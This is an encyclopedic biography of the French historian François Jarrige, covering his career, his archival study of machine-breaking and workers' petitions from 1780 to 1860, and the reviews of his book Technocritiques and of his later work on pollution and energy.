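# François Jarrige: historian of industrialization and of the criticism of technology

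## Training, university posts and research groups

François Jarrige is a French historian of the nineteenth century who teaches at the university in Dijon, in Burgundy. He studies industrialization, and in particular what people who objected to new machines did and argued, and how later generations remembered them. Machine-breaking is the plainest form of objection. Workers, artisans and peasants deliberately destroyed machines in several European countries, mostly between about 1780 and 1860. Luddism is the English episode of 1811–1816, when textile workers wrecked machinery in the name of "Ned Ludd", who probably never existed; people now use the word for any organized refusal of a technology. Technocritique, a broader term that Jarrige put in the title of a 2014 book, covers criticism of particular technologies and of the idea that technical change is always progress, whether from workers,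 thinkers or movements.

Debates about AI keep returning to the Luddites, which is the main reason people ask Jarrige, a specialist in shearing machines and steam threshers, about AI. Atlantico's *Qui étaient les luddites ?* (2026), an article on a French news site, describes the Luddites as artisans who protested against the social upheaval of industrialization, and connects their legacy to today's arguments over AI. According to LIR3S's *François Jarrige*, the CV on his laboratory's website, a cyberjustice laboratory at the Université de Montréal invited him to lecture in October 2018 on conflicts over technology at the start of the industrial era. Three years later he contributed a chapter, "A genealogy of technocritics", to a Montreal collection on AI and law. The CV mentions no technical training in computing, and he draws instead on his knowledge of earlier conflicts over machines and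 his firm views about them.

### From Paris to Dijon

Jarrige studied at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, where he took first degrees in history (1999) and philosophy (2000). His *maîtrise*, a fourth-year research dissertation, dealt with the petitions that French citizens sent to the Legislative Assembly in 1849 and 1850. It was not about machines, but he kept using petitions as sources. His first article in a history journal, in 2004, concerned the petitions of May 1850 against restricting the vote. He later wrote about French workers' petitions against machines in 1848, and about three petitions of the early 1830s that asked the British Parliament to tax machines. When people left few books or letters, petitions are one of a historian's better chances of reading their reasons in something like their own words.

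Jarrige then passed two competitive examinations that recruit secondary-school teachers, the CAPES in 2001 and the harder agrégation in 2002. In history, the agrégation is also nearly a requirement for a university career. In 2003 he completed a DEA on French workers' resistance to machinery. The DEA was a one-year research diploma that led to the doctorate. Christophe Charle, a social and cultural historian who compares European societies, supervised both his DEA and his doctoral thesis.

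The thesis widened the subject from France to England and Belgium, over the years 1780 to 1860, and ran to 797 pages. Its title, *Au temps des « tueuses de bras »*, means roughly "in the time of the arm-killers". "Arms" here are what English calls hands, the workers a machine would replace. Jarrige defended it on 8 December 2007 before six historians:

- Christophe Charle (Paris 1), the supervisor
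- Frédéric Chauvaud (Poitiers), who works on violence and the courts
- Gérard Gayot (Lille 3), a historian of the woollen industry
- Eric Hobsbawm (London)
- Philippe Minard (Paris 8 and the École des hautes études en sciences sociales), an economic and social historian
- Michel Pigenet (Paris 1), a labour historian

The most notable member of Jarrige's jury was Hobsbawm, who had done more than anyone to make machine-breaking a respectable subject. His 1952 essay "The Machine Breakers" had treated it as a bargaining tactic rather than blind rage. The jury unanimously gave Jarrige the highest grade, with its congratulations. Jarrige and Nicolas Delalande later interviewed Hobsbawm for an online review. Jarrige also wrote about Hobsbawm's work and political commitment in 2013, and in 2014 he spoke about how to write on violent protest at a London conference on history after Hobsbawm.

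In 2008, Jarrige's thesis won the tenth François Bourdon history prize, for work on technology, companies and industrial societies. The Académie François Bourdon in Le Creusot awards the prize with the Arts et Métiers foundation, and Jarrige now sits on the academy's scientific council. The thesis was published as a book in 2009. In it, he argues that machine-breaking was often a way of negotiating the terms on which industry arrived.

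Paris 1 paid Jarrige to research and teach from 2003 to 2006. He then held temporary lectureships, at Angers until 2008 and at the Université du Maine in Le Mans until 2010. On 1 September 2010 he took up a permanent post at Dijon as maître de conférences, a rank below full professor that combines teaching with research.

He was then a junior member of the Institut universitaire de France, a national scheme that gives selected academics time for research, from 2016 to 2021. LIR3S gives these dates, but Université de Bourgogne's *François Jarrige*, a faculty page with his courses for 2022–2023, gives 2017–2022. The LIR3S dates are right, because a ministerial order in MENESR's *Bulletin officiel n°18 du 5 mai 2016* (2016), the gazette of the ministry that then ran higher education, appointed him for five years from 1 October 2016. The following year's appointments, in MENESR's *Bulletin officiel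 n°18 du 4 mai 2017* (2017), do not include him.

Members keep their posts but give up two thirds of their teaching, so he had more time to write during those five years. In that period he published a world history of industrial pollution with Thomas Le Roux (2017) and edited a history of alternative energies with Alexis Vrignon (2020). The pollution book must have been well under way before his teaching was reduced, though. He had already worked on industrial risks and accidents in a programme that Le Roux led from 2011 to 2014, with money from the City of Paris.

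In 2023 Jarrige obtained the HDR (*habilitation à diriger des recherches*) at Université Paris Cité, with the historian of technology Liliane Hilaire-Pérez as his sponsor. The HDR is a qualification above the doctorate that allows academics to supervise theses and apply for professorships. Candidates submit an unpublished piece of research, and his was about animals used as engines in the industrial age, such as the horses that walked in circles to drive pumps, mills and threshing machines. A trade publisher released it the same year as *La ronde des bêtes*. Jarrige co-supervises three doctoral theses begun between 2019 and 2022, and since obtaining the HDR he has become sole supervisor of a fourth, begun in September 2024. Their topics are birds and crop pests, railway nuisances, the effect of smoke on plants, and the French oil trade.

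He was still maître de conférences as of spring 2025, the date of the latest entries on his CV. English-language biographies can mislead because they translate this grade in different ways. He is an "Associate Professor" in EHNE's *François Jarrige*, from an online encyclopedia of European history, and a "senior lecturer" in Green European Journal's *François Jarrige*.

His employer has changed its name, too. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Décret no 2024-1157 du 4 décembre 2024* (2024) replaced the "Université de Dijon" with Université Bourgogne Europe on 1 January 2025. Hardly anyone used the older name outside official documents, and Université Bourgogne Europe describes itself as the former University of Burgundy. All three names refer to the same institution, and most biographies of Jarrige still use "University of Burgundy".

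His teaching there is less specialized than his books. According to the Université de Bourgogne page, in 2022–2023 he taught first-year students about everyday life in nineteenth-century France and about religion and disenchantment. He also taught a course on epidemics in history. His third-year course, a global history of energy in the nineteenth century, was the only one listed that was directly about his research subject. He also runs the final year of the master's degree that trains archivists.

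### Laboratory, networks and journals

Jarrige belongs to LIR3S, an interdisciplinary laboratory on "societies, sensibilities, care" that the university runs jointly with the CNRS, the national research organization. Industrial history is only one of the subjects it covers. According to RNSR's *LIR3S Laboratoire Interdisciplinaire de Recherches "Sociétés, Sensibilités, Soin"*, the laboratory's entry in the national register of research units, Pierre Ancet has directed it since September 2024, and its research combines early modern and modern history with art history and neighbouring disciplines.

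The laboratory's workshop on transitions is closer to Jarrige's interests. It has an online "critical and speculative vocabulary" of the subject, and he has written for it on industrial pollution, with Le Roux, and in 2025 on the weakening of France's environmental police, with Yannick Sencébé. Jarrige is hostile to the word "transition" itself, and in February 2020 he published an article in *Le Monde* titled "Il n'y a pas de transition énergétique" ("There is no energy transition").

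Beyond his work in Dijon, Jarrige belongs to RUCHE, a network of university researchers in environmental history, and has presented papers at its conferences. In 2012, at a conference on technology and the environment, he spoke about attempts to mechanize retting, the soaking of flax and hemp until the fibres come loose. Retting fouled rivers, so inventors offered machines as a way to end the pollution as well as save labour. In 2016, at a conference on energy since antiquity, he presented a paper on French bakeries between 1780 and 1930.

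Jarrige is general secretary and a board member of the Société d'histoire de la Révolution de 1848, a learned society for historians of that revolution and the other upheavals of the nineteenth century. He has written about how crowds attacked machines and railway lines after the February revolution in Paris, and how workers petitioned the new republic about machinery. He has also written some twenty entries for a biographical dictionary of the leaders of 1848.

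He is also on the editorial committee of the *Revue d'histoire du XIXe siècle*, the society's journal. He has co-edited five of its issues since 2010, and has done more there than anywhere else to set topics for other historians. The issues include one on technology in everyday life (2012), one on animals in the nineteenth century (2017), and the most recent, on food and politics (2025). The issue on animals came out six years before his own book on animal power.

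LIR3S lists Jarrige as a committee member of *Artefact*, a specialist journal for the history of technology. He also writes for the journal, and in 2020 he published a study there of how accidents and risks affected the choice between horse-powered and steam-powered threshing machines in the French countryside. His articles tend to combine the question of why farmers chose one machine over another with questions more common in labour history, such as who was injured by the machine or lost winter work because of it.

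Jarrige's work on bakeries is probably the best example of how he combines labour history, the history of technology, energy history and the history of socialism. In 2010 he wrote in *Annales*, France's most prominent history journal, about the nineteenth-century controversy over new baking techniques. In 2012 he studied the same controversy through bakers' bodies and gestures, and in 2016 he examined how contemporaries measured the productivity of those bodies. A 2019 chapter traced the sources of power that drove kneading machines. A 2020 chapter covered cooperative bakeries, some of which adopted mechanical kneading to spare their workers. These cooperatives do not fit the expectation that workers' movements would oppose machines.

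Jarrige's interests in labour history and ecology overlapped from early in his career. In 2004, three years before he defended his thesis, he was already publishing on workers' resistance to "technical progress" and on opposition to the railways in *L'Écologiste*, an environmental magazine. His emphasis has since shifted from workers who fought machines, the subject of his doctorate, to pollution, energy and animals, which take up much of what he has written since the mid-2010s.

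*Terrestres*, where he also has a committee role, is the most openly political of these affiliations. It describes itself as a journal of "radical ecologies", and its standing headings include technocritique, degrowth (the position that rich societies should deliberately produce and consume less), feminism and climate. He has written there about breakdowns and repair, concrete, and a small publishing house hostile to digital technology. His CV lists the essay on repair among his academic articles and the other two among his book reviews, so readers cannot tell from the list alone which pieces are archival research and which are interventions in a debate. The distinction matters because an article in *Annales* or *Artefact* has to persuade historians who may not share his politics, while an essay in *Terrestres* starts from commitments stated on the journal's masthead.

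People who use the word technocritique disagree about it. In October 2026, *Terrestres* published *Qu'est-ce que la technocritique ?* (Allier and Lapière-Bourrély, 2026), a reply by two historians to the sociologist Irénée Régnauld, whose book *La sommation technologique* offers what he calls an internal critique of technocritique. The historians return to the foundations of what they regard as a current of thought and stress the material side of technologies.

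## The archival study of machine-breaking, 1780–1860

Jarrige spent years studying machine-breaking, the most violent form of technocritique, before he wrote about technocritique in general. He was already using the workers' phrase *tueuse de bras* ("arm-killer") in 2003, in the title of his DEA dissertation, which runs from the arm-killer to "the tamed machine". He told roughly the same story six years later in *Au temps des « tueuses de bras »* (Jarrige, 2009), which reduced the thesis to a book of 372 pages. The book covers where and when people broke machines, then how and why they did it, and finally how employers, governments and economists responded. He argues that industrial society came out of a long confrontation between people who worked in different ways and imagined different futures, and that it could have developed by other routes.

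French historians had written little about machine-breaking. According to *Ludd est de retour*, a review of Jarrige's 2009 books in the radical left journal *Contretemps*, the main earlier work on France was a 1978 article by Michelle Perrot, a historian of strikes, and hardly anyone in France used the word "Luddite" before 2006. That year Jarrige, Vincent Bourdeau and Julien Vincent published *Les Luddites*, one of the first French books on the English movement.

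Bourdeau, Jarrige and Vincent also wrote an article, *Le passé d'une désillusion* (2006), about the study of machine-breaking since E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), which rescued the Luddites from ridicule. Thompson had combined Marxist politics with exacting scholarship. They argue that the historians who followed him gave up his militancy, while the ecological activists who took up the Luddites in the 1990s were less convincing as historians. Jarrige has since tried to be both a historian and an activist, though mostly in separate books.

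### Different trades, different conflicts

Historians have often treated English cotton as the standard route to industry and measured other countries against it. Jarrige compared England with France and Belgium, and cotton with several other trades. The historian of technology Liliane Perez, in *Les machines en procès*, a 2010 review of the book, considers the comparison essential. (As Liliane Hilaire-Pérez, she later sponsored his HDR.)

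The pattern varied even within the cotton industry. Norman workers rioted often and violently in the last years of the Ancien Régime, when new machines arrived during an economic crisis. The riots did not continue in the next century, although mechanized spinning mills kept spreading. Elsewhere in France, conflicts over cotton machinery were even more sporadic. Machines alone therefore do not explain the violence, and a historian also has to look at the state of trade and at who controlled the work.

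Control of the work mattered a great deal in the wool trade. Workers were most violent in the west of England, where merchants dominated the trade. In Yorkshire, independent artisans rebelled against the move into factories. Jarrige relied on existing local studies for England. For the Continent, he used Gérard Gayot's research on cloth shearers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and his own searches in French departmental archives. He found sharp contrasts between Verviers (now in Belgium), the north of France and the south. In the south, people in Vienne, a wool town below Lyon, rose against a shearing machine in 1819. Jarrige returned to this conflict in *Se soulever contre l'innovation ?* ("Rising up against innovation?"), a short article published in an economics journal in 2024.

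Perez thinks the chapter on urban crafts is the most original, because historians knew less about them. In these crafts, the French were more combative than the English. Printers opposed mechanical presses, especially during revolutions, and the decorative trades resisted strongly in Paris, where their workers were numerous and powerful. Clothing production mechanized late and with difficulty. These small producers, worried about their independence and the quality of their goods, differed greatly from the usual picture of a mob outside a mill.

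By the middle of the century, machine-breaking was fading in England, but it broke out again in France and Belgium. *Dire le refus des machines* (Jarrige 2009), an article on the French workers' petitions of 1848, gives much of the background. France was still mainly a country of farms and small workshops, and in many trades the contest with machines was far from settled. Bankruptcies and idle looms had thrown people out of work, and employers were cutting wages. Then the revolution of February 1848 brought down the monarchy, and in many places nobody was clearly in charge for a few days. Farm workers resented threshing machines because threshing by hand had given them work in winter. Jarrige treats the attacks on these machines separately and classifies them by type. He also traces how country people later began to build new social ties around the same machines.

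### Who broke the machines

The rioters were artisans and journeymen with strong attachments to their town or village. Jarrige's evidence for this counts strongly against the old idea that machine-breakers were inexperienced factory hands who had failed to adapt. Many of the rioters came from trades that had been devising and improving techniques for generations. They were also used to acting together, which helped them organize in secret and, in 1830 and 1848, form open associations.

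The workers also understood the machines they broke. Jarrige noticed that they often took great care to dismantle a machine so that nobody could repair it. Perez calls this finding essential because it connects the violence to a craft culture that prized careful assembly.

The main trial Jarrige uses in his article on 1848 concerns Romilly-sur-Seine, a small hosiery town in Champagne. On 28 February 1848, town officials were announcing the Republic in the streets when a group of workers gathered, shouting "Down with the circular frames!" Employers had recently brought in these machines, which knitted much faster than the ordinary stocking frame. The crowd destroyed nearly a hundred of them, worth about 40,000 francs. They kept repeating that they would damage nothing but the circular frames, and people in the street applauded. The police commissioner could do nothing. He testified on 11 March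 that most of the onlookers, who had come out of curiosity when they heard the drum, approved and said the rioters should be left to it.

Jarrige thinks the workers saw the destruction as a logical consequence of the new Republic and its promise of a right to work. They used moral and legal language to present the riot as a kind of popular justice. Their choice of target is good evidence of a specific grievance. The commissioner's testimony is weaker evidence on its own, because he had failed to protect the frames and could use the crowd's approval as an excuse. The link to the right to work is plausible, but it depends mostly on the date and on Jarrige's reading of what the rioters said.

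### Hobsbawm, Thompson and the fair price

In the introduction to his book, Jarrige acknowledges that he follows Hobsbawm in refusing to see machine-breaking as a simple rejection of machines. He also credits Thompson with the idea that the working class grew out of experiences of work well beyond the factory, which is why it makes sense to look for machine-breakers among printers and threshers.

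Thompson's explanation fits the Romilly case better than Hobsbawm's. Hobsbawm's bargaining theory works best where workers smashed whatever their employer owned to get higher wages, whereas the stocking-knitters picked out one device that was undercutting them. For a case like this, Jarrige turns to what Thompson called the "moral economy", a term he developed in a 1971 article on eighteenth-century food riots. Thompson argued that the rioters were enforcing a shared understanding of what merchants and the poor owed one another. In *E. P. Thompson*, an essay on the historian's life and politics, Jarrige (2016) stresses how disciplined and rational such crowds appear in Thompson's account.

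Jarrige finds the same outlook among workers in 1848, but he corrects other scholars' use of the term "moral economy" by arguing that it was not the opposite of the market. Petitioners wanted a fair return for their work and access to the market on equal terms, and they objected to machines that gave a few rich owners an enormous capacity to produce. This reading of the petitions is persuasive, but it stretches a concept that Thompson devised for an older rural society. As Jarrige recounts in the 2016 essay, Thompson later tried to restrict the concept because so many people were applying it to other things.

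Jarrige also owes Thompson an interest in law. In *Whigs and Hunters* (1975), a study of poachers, Thompson treated the law as something people fought over and ordinary people could sometimes use for their own side. Jarrige's machine-breakers similarly talk about rights and justice, even while committing a crime.

Research on England has produced similar findings. In *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, Griffin examined the waves of destruction between 1811 and 1830, the last by farm labourers, and concluded that the protesters generally opposed machinery's effects on labour and society rather than innovation itself.

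### What forty petitions can show

Trial records cover the few people whom the authorities caught, and they mostly contain answers to magistrates' questions. Police reports are good on places and numbers but much less reliable on motives. Petitions come closer to the workers' own reasons. Jarrige collected about forty from 1848 that asked the authorities to ban or limit machines, among countless petitions on other subjects. He acknowledges that opposition to machines was far from the main demand that spring, when workers complained more about subcontracting and rates of pay.

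The petitioners wrote mostly about money. Nailmakers in the Ardennes reported that their daily earnings had fallen from two francs or a little more to one franc at most. The women who cut rabbit fur in Paris had earned 10 to 12 francs a week, enough to feed their children and put their daughters to a trade. They now earned between 50 and 75 centimes a day, and they blamed machines that the richest masters had adopted. Workers in Châlons complained that a dozen men had all the threshing while two hundred were on the street. Jarrige notes that the general slump was also pushing wages down, and that mechanization cannot account for all of the fall.

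Jarrige also warns against treating petitions as a direct record of what petitioners thought, because people wrote what they hoped a particular official would accept. Manufacturers signed some petitions alongside their workers, and for a few months in 1848 all sorts of people called themselves workers because it was to their advantage.

This matters most for his central finding, which is that demands to ban machines were giving way to demands to regulate them. Some petitioners still wanted a ban, like the nailmakers, and the commerce ministry told one group of them that their hatred of machines was senseless and possibly criminal. Others asked for something milder:

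- Stocking-knitters in the Oise wanted a heavy business tax on circular frames, in proportion to how much work the frames did.
- Three hundred workers at Fleury-sur-Andelle proposed a local commission, half theorists and half practical men, to regulate the introduction of machines.
- Parisian printers asked the government to reserve some of its work for hand presses.
- A Parisian watchmaker wanted a European law against using machines for commerce, presumably because a country that acted alone would lose trade.

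Jarrige argues that it had become almost impossible to speak of rejecting machines outright, so workers adapted their language to get a hearing. He may well be right, and the events at Romilly show that some people still wanted the machines gone. But a petition for a tax would read the same whether the petitioners secretly wanted a ban or had come to prefer a tax. Jarrige's evidence that the arguments changed is therefore stronger than his evidence that private opinions stayed the same.

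### Bargaining, repression and lessons in progress

Jarrige argues that riots gave workers some power to negotiate how new techniques were introduced by employers, whose reactions he says varied widely. English repression was harsh, yet in both England and France some officials listened to the machine-breakers' case and attempted conciliation. In his view, French workers relied on conciliation because the Revolution had left them with few institutions of their own. Perez thinks that claim needs more debate.

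Jarrige also distances himself from the old complaint that machine-breakers held back the French economy. Other historians give resistance more weight as an obstacle. Horn's *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (2005) describes the labouring classes' resistance as a real barrier to mechanization and technology transfer that heroic accounts of industrialization overlook. The two historians can agree that the riots had consequences, but Jarrige is more interested in the terms on which machines were introduced than in how long the riots delayed them.

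Perrot had asked in the 1970s why people stopped breaking machines. Jarrige finds part of the answer in the workers' own movements. From the 1820s, radicals and socialists increasingly told workers that machines could free them, provided society was organized differently. In the first days of the 1848 revolution, the newspaper *L'Atelier* published an appeal not to break machines, and the socialist Louis Blanc told workers' delegates that a labour-saving invention was an immeasurable benefit that a bad system had turned into a cause of misery.

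Jarrige also studies what he calls the "pedagogy of machines", the manuals and lectures that economists and reformers produced to persuade the public that machinery was good for it, often in the language of catechism and conversion. The French state joined in, especially after 1848, and graduates of the École polytechnique, the elite engineering school, were prominent in the teaching associations. The legend of Joseph-Marie Jacquard, inventor of the loom attachment that bears his name, made him a hero and made the workers who objected seem backward.

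Contretemps treats this as the solution to Perrot's problem, which seems too hasty. A manual is evidence of what its author wanted workers to believe, and Jarrige would need other sources to show how many of them believed it. Repression must also have had some influence, as must the fact that the machines were not going away. Some workers accepted machines on their own terms. Hatters' delegates to the 1867 exhibition in Paris insisted that machines still needed the intelligent help of the hand.

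### Were the artisans "traditional"?

Perez praises the book highly. She finds Jarrige convincing on the rioters' culture of work, and thinks his greatest contribution is probably his attention to the variety of machine-breaking, well beyond the factory. Her main objection is to the words "traditional" and "immobile", which he uses to describe the techniques of urban artisans. Research on these trades, especially those making luxury goods, has shown that artisans were constantly inventing new patterns, alloys, finishes and tools, and that many took out patents. She also criticizes him for basing his description of their workshops on the *Encyclopédie*, the eighteenth-century reference work, because its descriptions helped to create a myth of the craftsman and are a poor guide to how people organized the work.

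Perez wrote her habilitation on technical culture in eighteenth-century London, and her objection is serious. "Immobile" is close to what the machine-breakers' enemies said about them, and Jarrige spends the last part of his book arguing against that image. But the correction does not defeat his argument. If the artisans were inventors, they were defending another way of improving production when they resisted machines, with more attention to quality and less to saving labour. That fits his claim that industrialization had several possible paths better than his own wording does.

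Reviewers in Contretemps wanted Jarrige to distinguish *technique*, the tools and know-how that all human societies have, from *technologie*, the alliance of science and industry that appeared with the industrial revolution. Without this distinction, they argue, opponents can too easily dismiss any critic of industry as an enemy of tools in general.

That criticism applies most strongly to *Face au monstre mécanique*, the 172-page popular history of resistance to technology that Jarrige published in the same year. It runs from antiquity to the present but centres on machine-breaking. In the medieval chapters, Jarrige makes a point much like the one in his thesis: peasants opposed large mills because the mills took away their independence and gave power to lords and merchants. But a short book on such a long period has to group very different people together. In a sympathetic review, the French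 internet engineer Bortzmeyer (2010) objects strongly to the inclusion of Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Placing him alongside the stocking-knitters of Romilly, who broke frames that were depriving them of their living, does the knitters a disservice.

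## Long-range histories of technology, pollution and energy

Jarrige returned to the long history told in *Face au monstre mécanique* five years later with *Technocritiques* (2014), a book more than twice as long. It covers over two centuries of objections to technology, from the first textile machines to genetically modified crops. According to Simard's very favourable review in *Scientia Canadensis*, *François Jarrige. Technocritiques* (2016), he borrowed the title word from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy.

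*Technocritiques* is a synthesis, built mostly from what other scholars have published. Jarrige searched departmental archives for his thesis, but nobody could do that for a book that covers ancient Greece, colonial India and post-war France. *Notes* (2016), the endnotes to the paperback edition, run to 59 pages, and none of the 116 notes to the introduction and first chapter refers to an archive, which is normal for a chapter that starts in antiquity. A sceptical reader should mainly check whether Jarrige chose cases because they fit his argument, rather than whether he misread a petition, which was the main danger in the thesis.

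### Two centuries of objections

Jarrige dates technocritique from industrialization. He argues that earlier tools extended the hand and skill of their users, and nobody had reason to resist technology as a force in its own right. Industrial machines took control of the work away from their operators.

In Jarrige's first period, 1800–1850, machines were still controversial, and criticism came from many directions besides the machine-breakers. *Techno-critics according to François Jarrige* (2019), a post on a blog about start-ups, translates his passage on three writers. Thomas Carlyle, who named his time the "mechanical age", complained about competition and unfair distribution, and asked why Britain had to undersell every other nation for ever. The historian Jules Michelet thought machines served democracy by bringing useful goods within reach of the poorest, but also that they were creating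 a wretched population of "men-machines". John Stuart Mill imagined a "stationary state", an economy that had stopped growing, in which new inventions would shorten work instead of adding to wealth.

The early socialists wanted to "civilize" technical change through cooperative production. Jarrige holds them partly responsible for what followed, because they helped spread the idea that technology is neutral and only its owners matter.

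Between 1850 and 1945 that idea became dominant. Industrial exhibitions and popular science books encouraged people to equate technical progress with social progress, and trade unions increasingly asked for higher wages or shorter hours instead of fighting machines. Critics remained, but they were marginal. The English art critic John Ruskin planned a community that would allow wind and water power but ban steam. In India, Gandhi defended local crafts against the industry that colonial rule had brought.

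Tremblay-Boily (2017), in *François Jarrige, Technocritiques*, a review for a Quebec journal of political history, calls the car the most telling example from this period. Early cars were toys for the rich, and people objected to their speed, danger and nuisance. Public opinion favoured strict rules several times. Manufacturers responded with advertising, magazines, motoring clubs and exhibitions, and in the United States they bought tram companies to dismantle them. After the First World War, most people regarded critics of the car as backward. Jarrige argues convincingly that carmakers worked hard for this result, but it is harder to say how much of it they caused. People also bought cars because they were useful, and a list of marketing campaigns is not enough to separate the two causes.

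Industrial warfare and the crisis of the 1930s revived criticism of technology among intellectuals such as Simone Weil, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, but the revival did not last. When the novelist Georges Bernanos published an attack on the rule of machines in 1946, it met a hostile reception because technology seemed to have just won the war for the Allies.

The last period Jarrige covers, from 1945 to the present, begins with forced modernization. In 1946 peasants in Savoy opposed a hydroelectric dam that would drive them from their homes, and the state sent as many police as the village had inhabitants. Technocritique revived around 1968 with the ecological movement. It faded in the 1980s, when computing seemed to make an economy without smoke or waste possible, and returned with the activists who pulled up genetically modified crops.

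Jarrige concludes that opposition to technology comes in cycles, growing in times of crisis and receding in periods of modernization like the 1850s, the 1920s and the years after 1945. This is plausible, but it is an impression from wide reading. Nobody has a yearly count of objections to technology like the one labour historians have for strikes, and one would be difficult to make.

### What the critics were against

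Jarrige argues that the real division is between those who think technologies are neutral tools and those, like himself, who see power and domination in them, rather than between people for and against technology. In his account, critics usually attacked a particular machine and the way it was imposed, often with another way of producing in mind.

Jarrige's best evidence comes from people who sold the machines. In the middle of the nineteenth century, makers of threshing machines promised large landowners that they could supervise their workers more easily and escape the "despotism" of organized farm labourers. The sellers had no sympathy with the labourers, yet they too described the machine as a means of control.

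Contretemps' *À vos ordres Général Ludd ?*, the most hostile of the reviews, rejects the idea that domination is built into machines. The reviewer argues that capital, rather than the frame itself, dominated the Luddites. They attacked a frame because it was their master's capital, invested to raise his profits, and because breaking it put pressure on him. Jarrige agrees that the Luddites did not oppose progress in general, but he insists that "in every case" workers were rejecting forms of power incorporated in the machine.

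"In every case" is too strong, although Contretemps' explanation is enough for the rabbit-fur cutters of 1848, who wrote about their daily earnings. The reviewer's distinction between capital and machine fails where employers chose a design for its effect on their workers. *De l'innovation héroïque au Technocène* (Jarrige 2019), an article on how ecological crises have changed the history of technology, cites David Noble's study of computer-controlled machine tools in American factories after 1945. Noble found that the new tools did more to move power from skilled machinists to office staff than to make production efficient. Capital explains why managers wanted this shift, but they achieved it through the design of the machine.

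### One word for all of them

*Technocritiques* groups together romantic poets, striking printers, Gandhi and anti-nuclear protesters. A reviewer in *Contretemps* calls the book almost a catalogue and complains that Jarrige never properly defines either technology or criticism of it. The reviewer thinks it is worse that Jarrige attributes an objection to technology to people whose real grievance was something else. Mabi's 2016 review for the online journal *La Vie des idées*, *Comment arrêter le progrès*, is friendlier but raises a similar doubt. Mabi asks whether hackers can really be the new Luddites, and points out that campaigns against surveillance are about much more than technology.

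Jarrige raises the question himself at the end of the book. He answers that all these people rejected a path they thought destructive, and devices they said impoverished them, alienated them or endangered the future. He also sorts their arguments into moral, social and environmental ones. This does not help much, because almost any complaint about a new device would fit these descriptions.

The word is still useful as the name of a subject. Jarrige can write about critics of technology, as another historian might write about critics of the Church, without suggesting that they agreed with one another. But he also treats them as a tradition that "we" could take up today, which is a problem because a Luddite and a Romantic poet may have wanted incompatible things.

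Jarrige gave a better definition of technology in 2019, which partly answers Contretemps' complaint that *Technocritiques* left the word undefined. He argues that technology has no essence and consists of materials, social relations and powers that differ from one period to another. He also distinguishes tools and know-how from *technologie* and "technoscience" (linked research, industry and large technical systems), which he regards as recent institutions.

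### Empathy and the two camps

Jarrige describes *Technocritiques* as a political history written with present concerns in mind and "full of empathy for its protagonists", though he says he has tried to keep in view how varied their experiences were. Zuppiroli, who has also written critically about technological promises, approves of this approach in *À quoi bon contester les nouvelles technologies ?*, his review for the journal *EspacesTemps*. He sees the book as a story of two camps, people who have machines at their disposal and people who are at the disposal of machines.

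Most histories of technology had dismissed its critics as ignorant, so empathy for them was a reasonable corrective. But Jarrige does not empathize equally with technology's supporters. He sets out to study the critics' reasons and the strategies that others used to silence them, which puts an engineer who sincerely believed that a dam would improve poor people's lives at a disadvantage from the start.

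Jarrige's own material also doesn't fit the picture of two camps well. Both the Communists and the liberal bourgeoisie supported the Savoy dam. American unions in the 1920s decided that they could not stop new machines and bargained over the effects. Some individuals changed their minds. Jules Verne began by making heroes of engineers but grew more worried about what they made, and the sociologist Georges Friedmann defended mechanization in the 1930s but criticized it after the war. Jarrige deserves credit for including these cases, which are among the most interesting in the book.

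Contretemps criticizes the book's point of view on better grounds, arguing that a history of technology centred on women would look quite different. Men kept women out of technical work, and women have often fought for access to technologies, including reproductive ones. A historian who looks for refusals will miss people who wanted a technology and could not get it.

### Slowing down, and who decides

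At the end of *Technocritiques*, Jarrige proposes keeping the hope of progress, which he thinks people need in order to act, but no longer measuring progress by technical change. He suggests that societies might choose "inaction", slow down and adopt gentler technologies.

Mabi regrets that the book doesn't discuss how a democracy would make such a choice. The Contretemps reviewer asks who the "we" in these pages is, since most people have never had a say in which machines industry builds. The reviewer would prefer oppressed groups to take control of technology than for everyone to renounce it. Both reviewers found the same gap, because Jarrige spends most of the book showing that the powerful imposed technologies on other people, and then appeals to everybody to choose differently. He also argues that official "consensus conferences", where citizens discuss a new technology, mainly contain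 protest because the organizers set the terms beforehand, so he needed to propose an alternative to them.

Jarrige borrows the idea of "disinvention" from the British historian David Edgerton, who observed that people eventually abandon most inventions. His examples include supersonic airliners, asbestos, the pesticide DDT and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. These examples show that a society can give up an established technology, but not that criticism caused it to do so. Airlines had commercial reasons to retire Concorde, and CFCs were easier to give up because industry had substitutes. Zuppiroli thinks criticism works slowly and cumulatively, and offers nuclear power as an example of a technology on its way out. That example looks weaker since France announced plans for six new reactors in 2022.

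### From the machine to what feeds it

The 2016 paperback has a new afterword on the "fetishism of the machine". Jarrige explains this idea most fully in the 2019 article, through the work of the anthropologist Alf Hornborg. Hornborg argues that people who admire a steam engine see an ingenious object and forget the fuel, land and labour that keep it running, much of which comes from poorer regions on unequal terms. A machine that saves time in Manchester may therefore use up somebody else's time and soil on a cotton plantation. Hornborg even calls modern technology a zero-sum game, which no fair institution could extend to everyone.

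Jarrige finds this approach very fruitful, and it draws attention to things that a history of inventions leaves out. But it is hard to reconcile with *Technocritiques*. If large modern machines by their nature depend on unequal exchange, then criticism should be aimed at nearly all of them rather than at particular ones.

His later books focus more on materials and energy than on protesters. In *La contamination du monde* (2017), which MIT Press published in English as *The Contamination of the Earth* in 2020, he and Thomas Le Roux treat pollution as a result of technical choices. French scholars had been slower than Americans to take up this subject. Unlike *Technocritiques*, this history can deal with the harm that technologies caused as well as the fears that led people to protest. At Minamata in Japan, for example, a chemical plant caused mass mercury poisoning.

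*Face à la puissance* (2020), edited with Alexis Vrignon, covers alternative energies and takes up the claim that industry could have developed differently. The 2019 article gives some of the evidence. At the end of the nineteenth century, six million factory-made windmills, with rotors that followed the wind, drove water pumps in the United States. In Britain, according to the historian Andreas Malm, engineers of the 1820s and 1830s planned large reservoirs that would have given mills in Lancashire and Scotland cheaper power than steam. But mill owners preferred to have their own engines rather than share water and coordinate with their neighbours.

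Malm's case is good evidence that price alone did not decide the choice between water and coal. It is weaker evidence that water could have replaced coal, because manufacturers benefit from having power whenever they need it, and demand for power kept growing. Supporters of the alternatives did not always have gentler politics, either. Some of the French engineers who experimented with solar heat hoped it would help to conquer Africa.

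### Horses beside the steam engine

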